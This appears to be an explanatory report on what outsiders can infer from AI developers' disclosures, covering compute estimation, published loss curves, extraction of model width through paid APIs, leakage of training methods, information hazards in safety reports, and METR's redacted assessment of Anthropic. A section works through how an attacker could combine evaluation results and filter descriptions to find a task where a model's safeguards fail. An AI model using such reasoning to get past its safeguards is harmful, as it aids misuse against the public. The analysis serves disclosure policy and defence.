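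## What can outsiders work out about a developer's models and methods?

Outsiders can often estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model, and sometimes how fast the company is improving, but it is much harder for them to learn how the company achieved the improvement. A rival can use an estimate of scale mostly to judge how far behind it is and how much it might have to spend, while knowing the method could let it catch up for less.

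### What developers leave out

Outsiders have to estimate because most companies don't disclose the figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they reveal about their models, from training data sources to economic effects. The average was 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies revealed least about.

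The fall in the average is hard to interpret, because the index changed many of its questions in 2025 and covered some companies for the first time. Still, some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

Companies were more willing to publish test results, but none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Outsiders therefore can't easily rule out that a surprisingly high score comes from training on similar questions.

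### Estimating a training run

The analyst in the invented example multiplied the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. Useful speed is itself the product of two numbers, so the full calculation is

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend some of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. The total is

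100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The manufacturer publishes the peak speed. An outsider might get the number of chips from a press release or estimate it from a data centre's power supply, and take the utilisation from engineering papers about similar runs. The time is harder to work out, because companies rarely announce when a run begins. If the chip count and the time could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the utilisation by a factor of 1.3, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost 3. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, and the estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.9.

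With a guess at the model's size, the outsider can also estimate how much text it trained on. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or part of a word). Two of these go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. This gives the rule

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

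Price and speed offer clues to N, because a larger model does more computation per token, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. If these clues suggest 500 billion parameters, D is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> divided by 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 100 trillion tokens. If the parameter estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, the range is 50 to 200 trillion. The company probably used less new text than this, since it may have repeated some text and spent part of the compute on later stages of training.

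Price is also a poor guide to size because it includes an unknown profit margin. And many models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only those in use. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, grades its estimates by confidence. It allows for an error of about a factor of 3 in estimates it calls confident, 10 in likely ones and 30 in speculative ones.

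Spending gives a much looser limit. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If each chip in the example cost $2 an hour, that would pay for five billion chip-hours, or about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. But a company also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so outsiders can infer little about any one model from this total.

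### A disclosure that tested the guesses

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. As the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many had taken far less, including some that had advanced the frontier.

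The remark immediately mattered to people with no interest in competing with Anthropic. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that it was bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If strong models need less compute than people thought, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

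Nesov also revised his own estimate. Working from hardware, prices and assumed profit margins, he had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which does give 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> under the 6ND rule. After McCandlish's remark, he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

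McCandlish had not named the models that fell below the limit, but Nesov thought that several versions of Opus 4 probably did. If he was right, his first estimate was at least three times too high, even though he knew the subject well. A smaller model, less text or both could bring the total under 10<sup>26</sup>, and he still had to choose among these explanations using the same uncertain evidence about prices and hardware.

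### Measurements through a public interface

In March 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind showed that outsiders could use ordinary paid access to work out the width of some commercial language models, meaning how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models. The team also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main products, but did not publish the result.

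A few days after the first team withheld the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers at the University of Southern California published an estimate of about 4,096. Open models of that width usually have about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo might be about that size, unless it used only some of its parameters for each token.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder, partly by restricting the numerical detail customers could get. The original disclosure did limited damage, since knowing a model's width isn't enough to build it. It was also a side effect of a product feature customers wanted, not of safety reporting.

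### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The most revealing recent disclosure was a chart that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows how well successive OpenAI models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to guess the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, which researchers call loss or log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

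Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress, and eventually to base common safety limits on it. He acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used the chart to estimate how fast the loss was falling. It fitted two straight lines to the losses and release dates of the 13 models that OpenAI had measured on the same set of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

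Other readers combined the chart with different facts and drew different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Since OpenAI's models had improved greatly, he inferred that nearly all the progress had come from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. He needed both the loss and the capability scores to infer which stage of training had improved.

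In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw tried to explain why the loss had suddenly begun to fall faster. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. According to industry reports, the company had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. The labels on Pachocki's chart suggested a gap of five or six months between that model and a later one, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw concluded that OpenAI had probably fixed a problem with its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used computing power it already had. gw offered this only as a baseline that other explanations should have to beat, and criticised METR for leaving it out.

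If gw is right, the sevenfold acceleration was partly a one-off recovery and may not last. The later rate also rests on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. He doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

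### Whom the inference served

METR's calculation was useful for judging how quickly AI is advancing, which is difficult now that many standard tests are too easy for the best models. Cotra welcomed the data because companies could track loss and set limits on it if they agreed to pace development. A member of the public who knew only the models' names and prices could not have discovered the change in February.

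A rival learned that OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve again, and roughly when. This might persuade a company whose own pretraining had stalled to look for the reason. But its researchers could already test the released models, and they couldn't compare OpenAI's loss figures directly with their own, because OpenAI had measured the loss on private code and companies divide text into tokens differently.

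The chart also leaves out training compute, the fragment a rival would most want. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training compute along the bottom in place of dates. Anyone who had that plot could separate the effect of extra compute from that of other changes, as the analyst in the invented example did. Outside estimates of compute are a weak substitute. If the figures for two models could each be wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7. An error that large could hide an algorithmic insight worth a fourfold increase in compute, or make one appear where there was none. The ratio is more reliable if the analyst has made the same error for both models, because the error then cancels out.

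On 4 December, Anthropic also published a loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was responding in kind to Pachocki. The charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 pointed out that the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

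Points like these are more useful to a competitor than a record of old models, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rival could use the November figures to decide how soon it needs a better product, but not to work out how to build one.

### How methods escape

Even if a rival could measure a company's hidden improvement exactly, it would still be unsure what caused it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined publicly known designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about ten million times fewer than a frontier model might,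 so the proportions could be quite different at full scale. Still, a rival that attributes an unexplained gain to a new model design may be overlooking an improvement in the data.

Outsiders have easier ways to get a method than inferring it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates how valuable such methods are. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, or almost a threefold gain in efficiency each year. An adversary that obtained the right ideas could save years of work.

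A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but the ideas behind it are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of the people who use them. Many of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways insights can leak or be stolen. The experts they consulted considered spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Employees may also accidentally reveal something in casual talk or at a conference. Someone who steals the weights may also be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

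The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to the part of the work they need, so that few people know a whole method. The lower levels of protection it describes are ordinary good practice. The highest levels include isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and would probably slow research down. Staff who change employers are a particular difficulty because they can remember what worked even if they take no documents with them.

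Published papers are the most open channel, but a company can also reveal a research direction without publishing its method. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published test results and said that it had used reinforcement learning, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. About ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a model that roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, along with a description of its method.

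After OpenAI announced o1, rivals such as DeepSeek may have needed little more than the news that its reinforcement learning approach worked and a rough idea of where to look. AI models did badly when Epoch AI asked them to reinvent a training method without such a hint, though DeepSeek also had skilled human researchers. We can't tell from this case how much the announcement helped. DeepSeek had published related work on reinforcement learning months before o1 appeared, and may already have been close. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be another way to catch up.

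### How much safety disclosures add

The hints about o1 came from a product launch, and OpenAI would have had to show customers that the model was better even if it had published nothing about safety. Prices, speeds and most test scores would also become public without safety reports, so a report that repeats them adds almost nothing to what a rival can infer. A report adds more when it covers unreleased models or shows which stage of training produced a gain, because the company's products may reveal neither.

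Anthropic was evidently worried about disclosures of this second kind when it reviewed METR's assessment of its research in autumn 2026. According to METR, the company described its redactions as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) still tried to identify some models that METR had left unnamed in a chart of capability scores. Two of them shared dates with public models, so dprkay inferred that they were different versions of the same pretrained models. Dprkay thought a third was probably one of Anthropic's larger Mythos models because of its timing and high score. Even if these guesses are correct, they don't show how Anthropic made the models.

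Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained loss figures like OpenAI's. If it did, Anthropic withheld them in early November and published similar ones a month later. Its lead was presumably no less valuable by then, but OpenAI had since shared its own figures and asked others to help set common limits. Anthropic therefore had more to gain from publishing and was no longer giving up information that its main rival kept to itself.

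Disclosures meant to reassure the public can combine to reveal commercially useful information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it allocates its compute. Suppose such a report showed that 25% went into training new models. Anyone who also had Epoch AI's figure of $10 billion per quarter for compute spending could estimate the training budget at about $2.5 billion per quarter. That estimate would be useful to a rival planning its own spending and to a government deciding whether a limit on training is realistic. But neither could tell from it which ideas the money had paid for. A developer that mainly wants to protect its methods would probably gain more from limiting how many of its staff know them than from removing such figures from its safety reports.

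## Can published safety findings combine into a danger to the public?

In principle, published safety findings could help someone do harm, for example by showing which dangerous tasks a model is good at and where its safeguards are weak. There is hardly any evidence that this has happened with AI. The closest precedents are a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over two bird flu papers and a dispute in 2026 over weaknesses that AI models found in encryption.

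### Four types of information hazard

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, divided information hazards into types, four of which are useful for sorting AI safety disclosures:

| Type | Source of the risk | Possible example in a safety disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | The exact settings of a filter |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details | A remark that one broad kind of request gets past the filter |
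| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to something potent, even if it is already known | A test result showing that a model is good at a particular dangerous task |
| Template hazard | An example that others can copy | A full account of how a criminal used a model |

A dangerous-capability result is usually an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that asking the model for help might be worthwhile, even though the result contains no instructions. A description of a safeguard and its gaps can be an idea hazard or a data hazard, depending on how exact it is. A named weakness, such as a flaw in a particular piece of software, is more dangerous by itself, because an attacker may only need to look it up and use it.

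These types can also reinforce one another. A technical detail that has gone unnoticed in the literature for years may become useful once a test result draws attention to it. A reviewer looking only for data hazards would approve both the detail and the test result.

### A test result and a description of a filter

Suppose a company tests its model on eight kinds of dangerous task, A to H. Its evaluation summary reports that the model matches human experts on C and F. A separate document on safeguards says that the filter on users' requests works poorly for F and H. Neither document alone identifies a task that the model does well and the filter handles poorly, but someone who reads both can identify F.

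How much this helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If the company closes an account after one wrong guess, an attacker with neither document has a 1 in 8 chance of picking F. Either document raises this to 1 in 2, and both together make it certain. If attempts are unlimited and carry no risk, the attacker will eventually find F without reading anything, so the documents only save time. If each wrong guess carries a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, the attacker's chance of reaching F is about 39 per cent with neither document, 85 per cent with one and 100 per cent with both.

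The documents therefore matter most when the company is good at catching people who probe its model. They matter less if they give little detail. If the company published only its filter's average failure rate, for example, the attacker would still have to guess between C and F. An attacker who reached F would still be far from causing harm, since the model's answer may be wrong or incomplete, and the attacker may lack the materials or skill to use it.

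### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

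That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, recommended that the journals publish both papers' general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's members explained in January 2012 that the full details would help a person, organisation or government to develop similar viruses for harmful purposes.

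Kawaoka replied in *Nature* that redacting his paper would not prevent this, because enough information was already public for someone to make such a virus. Fouchier had said that the mutations in his virus had all appeared separately in nature, though not together. The disagreement was largely about how much the papers added to what was already public. A flu specialist might have managed without them, but a less expert reader would not have known which of the many published mutations to combine. The papers would have identified the relevant mutations, serving a similar purpose to the physicists' reading list at Livermore.

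In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting attended mostly by flu specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The US board reconsidered in March, after the teams had revised their papers, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help health agencies spot dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. Both papers were published by the end of June.

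The reversal didn't settle whether someone could have pieced the work together from other sources. The board had changed its mind partly because of the benefits of publishing, and a third of the voting members still opposed releasing Fouchier's paper. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since, which is reassuring, but perhaps very few people have both the skill to make such a virus and the wish to release it.

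The redacted versions would still have revealed that an airborne form of the virus was possible. The board was willing to publish this, although it might have been the most useful fact for a laboratory deciding whether to attempt the work.

### Weaknesses in encryption

The encryption that protects websites, messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how one of the company's models found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published the findings because they did not affect any system in use.

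This worked well for HAWK. The scheme had survived two years of expert review, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. The attack on its smallest test version cut the work needed from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, roughly 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from the US process for choosing new standards before anyone depended on it.

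The companies handled their next findings very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the "post-quantum" standards, a newer generation of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

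The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to be limited to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

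Accounts of what happened next conflict. The joint statement did not mention a pause. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. But on 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause.

Pausing research differs from withholding a paper because nobody can steal or piece together a method that doesn't exist yet. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts the case for careful disclosure, particularly while people need time to assess and repair a weakness. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because mathematical discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If research slows and a rival finds a weakness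 first, defenders may get no warning.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause gains only a few months to perhaps two years and leaves defenders unsure what will break and when. He would still accept it if the consequences of a break were bad enough. His disagreement with Goldwasser therefore depends partly on how far behind the rivals are. A pause could give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems if rivals are two years behind, but would mostly deprive them of warning if rivals are only three months behind.

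### How much the bare news gave away

Outsiders had begun to suspect something before anyone announced it. In October, Birch highlighted an observation that cryptography was conspicuously absent from a large batch of mathematics papers OpenAI had released. This absence was the same kind of clue as the lack of fission papers that Flyorov noticed in 1942.

On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It mentioned "recent discoveries" by AI companies but did not identify the vulnerable algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, written within hours, Valsorda (2026) thought he knew which algorithms they were. The agency had told operators to check their systems for a list of algorithms that included most forms of elliptic curve cryptography, a common way to set up secure connections, but not two forms with longer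 keys. The list also left out RSA, an older method that the agency still allowed as a stopgap. The attack presumably worked on ordinary computers, because the discoveries had come from AI companies and the agency had reported no breakthrough in building quantum computers. Valsorda concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified RSA and one of the longer curves, so he would have expected them in the new advisory whether or not anyone had found an attack. This is a good objection, because a fragment is weak evidence for a conclusion if it would probably have appeared anyway.

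Other people kept adding fragments. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, combined the advisory with a press report that RSA was safe and with the list of algorithms the NSA had approved in 2015. He suspected that the agency had known of the weakness for a decade. By 5 December, the rumours recounted by Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, put the strength of a 256-bit curve at about 85 bits instead of 128. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so an attack would be almost nine trillion times easier, though Cook estimated that it might still cost around $100 million.

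Two days later, the New York Times reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). Valsorda had apparently identified the right family of algorithms on the first day. But neither he nor the others published a way to attack it, and they could not have learned how from the official statements.

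Knowing where a weakness lies may greatly help a government or company with a strong AI model, which can concentrate its computing power on one branch of mathematics knowing that there is something to find, but it is of little use to a criminal who cannot search for the weakness. The Times's sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. If OpenAI had heard a rumour first, a small hint was enough for a capable laboratory. If it hadn't, secrecy would not have stopped a second laboratory from finding the weakness soon after the first. Either possibility suggests that withholding the method will keep it from developers of similar ability only for a limited time.

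The government could hardly have given a useful warning without this risk, because defenders need to know which systems to replace first, and that information also helps attackers. Vagueness also caused problems. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA was affected as well. Prince later retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

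### The case against hiding safeguards

Computer security researchers have long criticised "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces the opposing view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. The paper concedes that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but objects to relying on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that hides its system loses the help of outsiders who might have found the flaw first. Publishing also teaches other designers to avoid the same mistake.

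Most researchers who find a flaw tell the developer privately and allow time for a repair before informing the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The delay limits the danger, and the prospect of publication gives the developer a reason to act.

This approach suits many AI safeguards. If the company in the example hides its filter's weakness on task F, an attacker who finds it by trial and error can keep using it until the company notices. If an outside tester reports the weakness, the company can strengthen the filter for every user at once, because the model runs on the company's servers. Once the repair works, publishing the old weakness helps an attacker much less.

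However, the analogy with ciphers is imperfect. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the design because security rested on a key, which its owner could change if someone stole it, but an AI filter has no equivalent of a key. It has to classify a wide variety of requests, and a fix that blocks one harmful request may miss a slightly different one. A detailed description of how the filter classifies requests can therefore stay useful to an attacker after the company has fixed the examples in the report.

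The argument for disclosure is weakest when nobody can fix the problem in time. Replacing encryption takes years, and as Hurst points out, upgrading a connection does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a newly published way around its safeguards may work on those copies indefinitely. Health agencies can respond to a new virus by developing vaccines and watching for outbreaks, and they need information to do so, but an attacker may be able to act sooner.

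A safety report can describe a gap in a filter, which the company can usually close before publishing. It can also reproduce hazardous biological information that a model gave to a tester, and changing the model later will not make that information harmless.

### How little evidence of harm there is

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone causing serious harm by combining AI safety disclosures. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers seldom explain how they prepared, and a company that catches one may not know what they had read. But developers have been publishing accounts of dangerous capabilities and imperfect safeguards for several years, so anyone who claims that the danger is already large should have evidence beyond the possibility of harm.

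The flu and encryption disputes don't fill this gap, because the sensitive material in both was a scientific discovery, not a report on how well a company had tested its model. The encryption case does show that experts can quickly narrow down what a secret is from official warnings, but the people known to have done so were mostly trying to help defenders.

Developers could measure the risk directly by asking two groups of testers to get past the same model's safeguards, giving only one group the published evaluations and safeguard descriptions, and comparing how often and how quickly each group succeeds. The difference would estimate how much the documents help attackers, at least those as skilled as the testers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

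## What is withheld about AI safety today, and on what grounds?

Frontier developers usually say they withhold safety information because it could help a competitor, and less often because it could help someone do harm. They seldom argue that an item is harmless alone but revealing when combined with others, although some of what they withhold would be hard to justify any other way. The rules for their published safety documents don't require them to say which argument they are relying on. The most detailed case on public record is METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

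### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. If a company's models help build their successors, the company may advance faster than anyone can check the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI can plausibly explain the increase. Anthropic had just disclosed, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

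METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

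Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

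The main evidence METR could publish was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That range runs from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier rate, so the published scores can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR also had other evidence that most readers will never see.

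### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

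These gaps affect some of the most important conclusions. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are missing. Mowshowitz lists as a central finding that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers who doubt either conclusion can't check the reasoning behind it.

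Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

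Neither McCandlish nor the company is reported to have mentioned what a rival could learn by combining the details with other facts. Their claim, taken literally, is that the information is sensitive in itself. This is easy to believe about some of the details. An analysis of what slows Anthropic's research down, and how its staff got around the problem, could help a rival who knew nothing else about the company.

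It is harder to believe that a bare number would help rivals. Suppose Anthropic had redacted a line reporting that better methods had made training five times as efficient in a year. A rival would learn from it how far behind it might be, but not how to catch up. The number would help much more if the rival also knew which stage of training had changed and roughly when. To justify the redaction on those grounds, Anthropic would have to make a mosaic argument and explain what its rivals already know. It may have good reasons of this kind, but it has not given them publicly.

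The closest this case comes to an explicit mosaic argument is METR's remark that some redactions were "themselves challenging to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information". To take an invented example, if METR had written that it could not discuss how much Anthropic's models gained from practising on problems written by other models, readers would have learned that Anthropic measures this gain and that METR thought it important. A rival might then have started its own research there. The description of a redaction can therefore be a piece of a mosaic, as an entry in a Vaughn index can be in a FOIA case.

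METR handled this problem by promising that its table and in-text notes covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know roughly where the important gaps are. They don't know whether the missing evidence is strong, and METR found much of it open to several interpretations. Publishing everything might not have ended the argument about how fast Anthropic is moving, but readers have more reason to want a second opinion when the evidence is ambiguous.

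Besides redacting information, Anthropic limited what outsiders could learn by dropping, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact.

METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives an evaluator a reason to be polite about what it is asked to remove, although METR was fairly blunt here. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

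### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research, and METR had read both the public version and a private one. In the public version, as Brinsa describes, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

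METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A member of the public who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a factor of only 1.3.

The difference between 1.97 and "less than 2" would hardly help a competitor build anything, even combined with other facts. Anthropic evidently came to a similar view, since it allowed METR to publish these details in November. The public wording may have been a simplification that nobody thought much about. Still, the omitted detail mattered for judging whether Anthropic was close to a limit it had set for itself, and Brinsa's account includes no argument that the detail was sensitive, alone or in combination.

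### What a reader could still work out

Most of the evidence was gone, but Cotra still used the published estimate to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from training models with more compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If total progress doubles but compute keeps growing at its old pace, compute still contributes half of the old total, so methods must contribute one and a half times the old total, three times as much as before. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

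Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra used, the two matter equally and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work. Speeding up discovery by a factor of two to three would therefore take four to nine times as much work. She raised the estimate to perhaps ten times because the easiest ideas get used up first.

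Cotra's result is close to one of the published fragments. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff estimated on average that the company's best model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. This is weak confirmation, since staff voted with emoji and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra called her figure very uncertain too.

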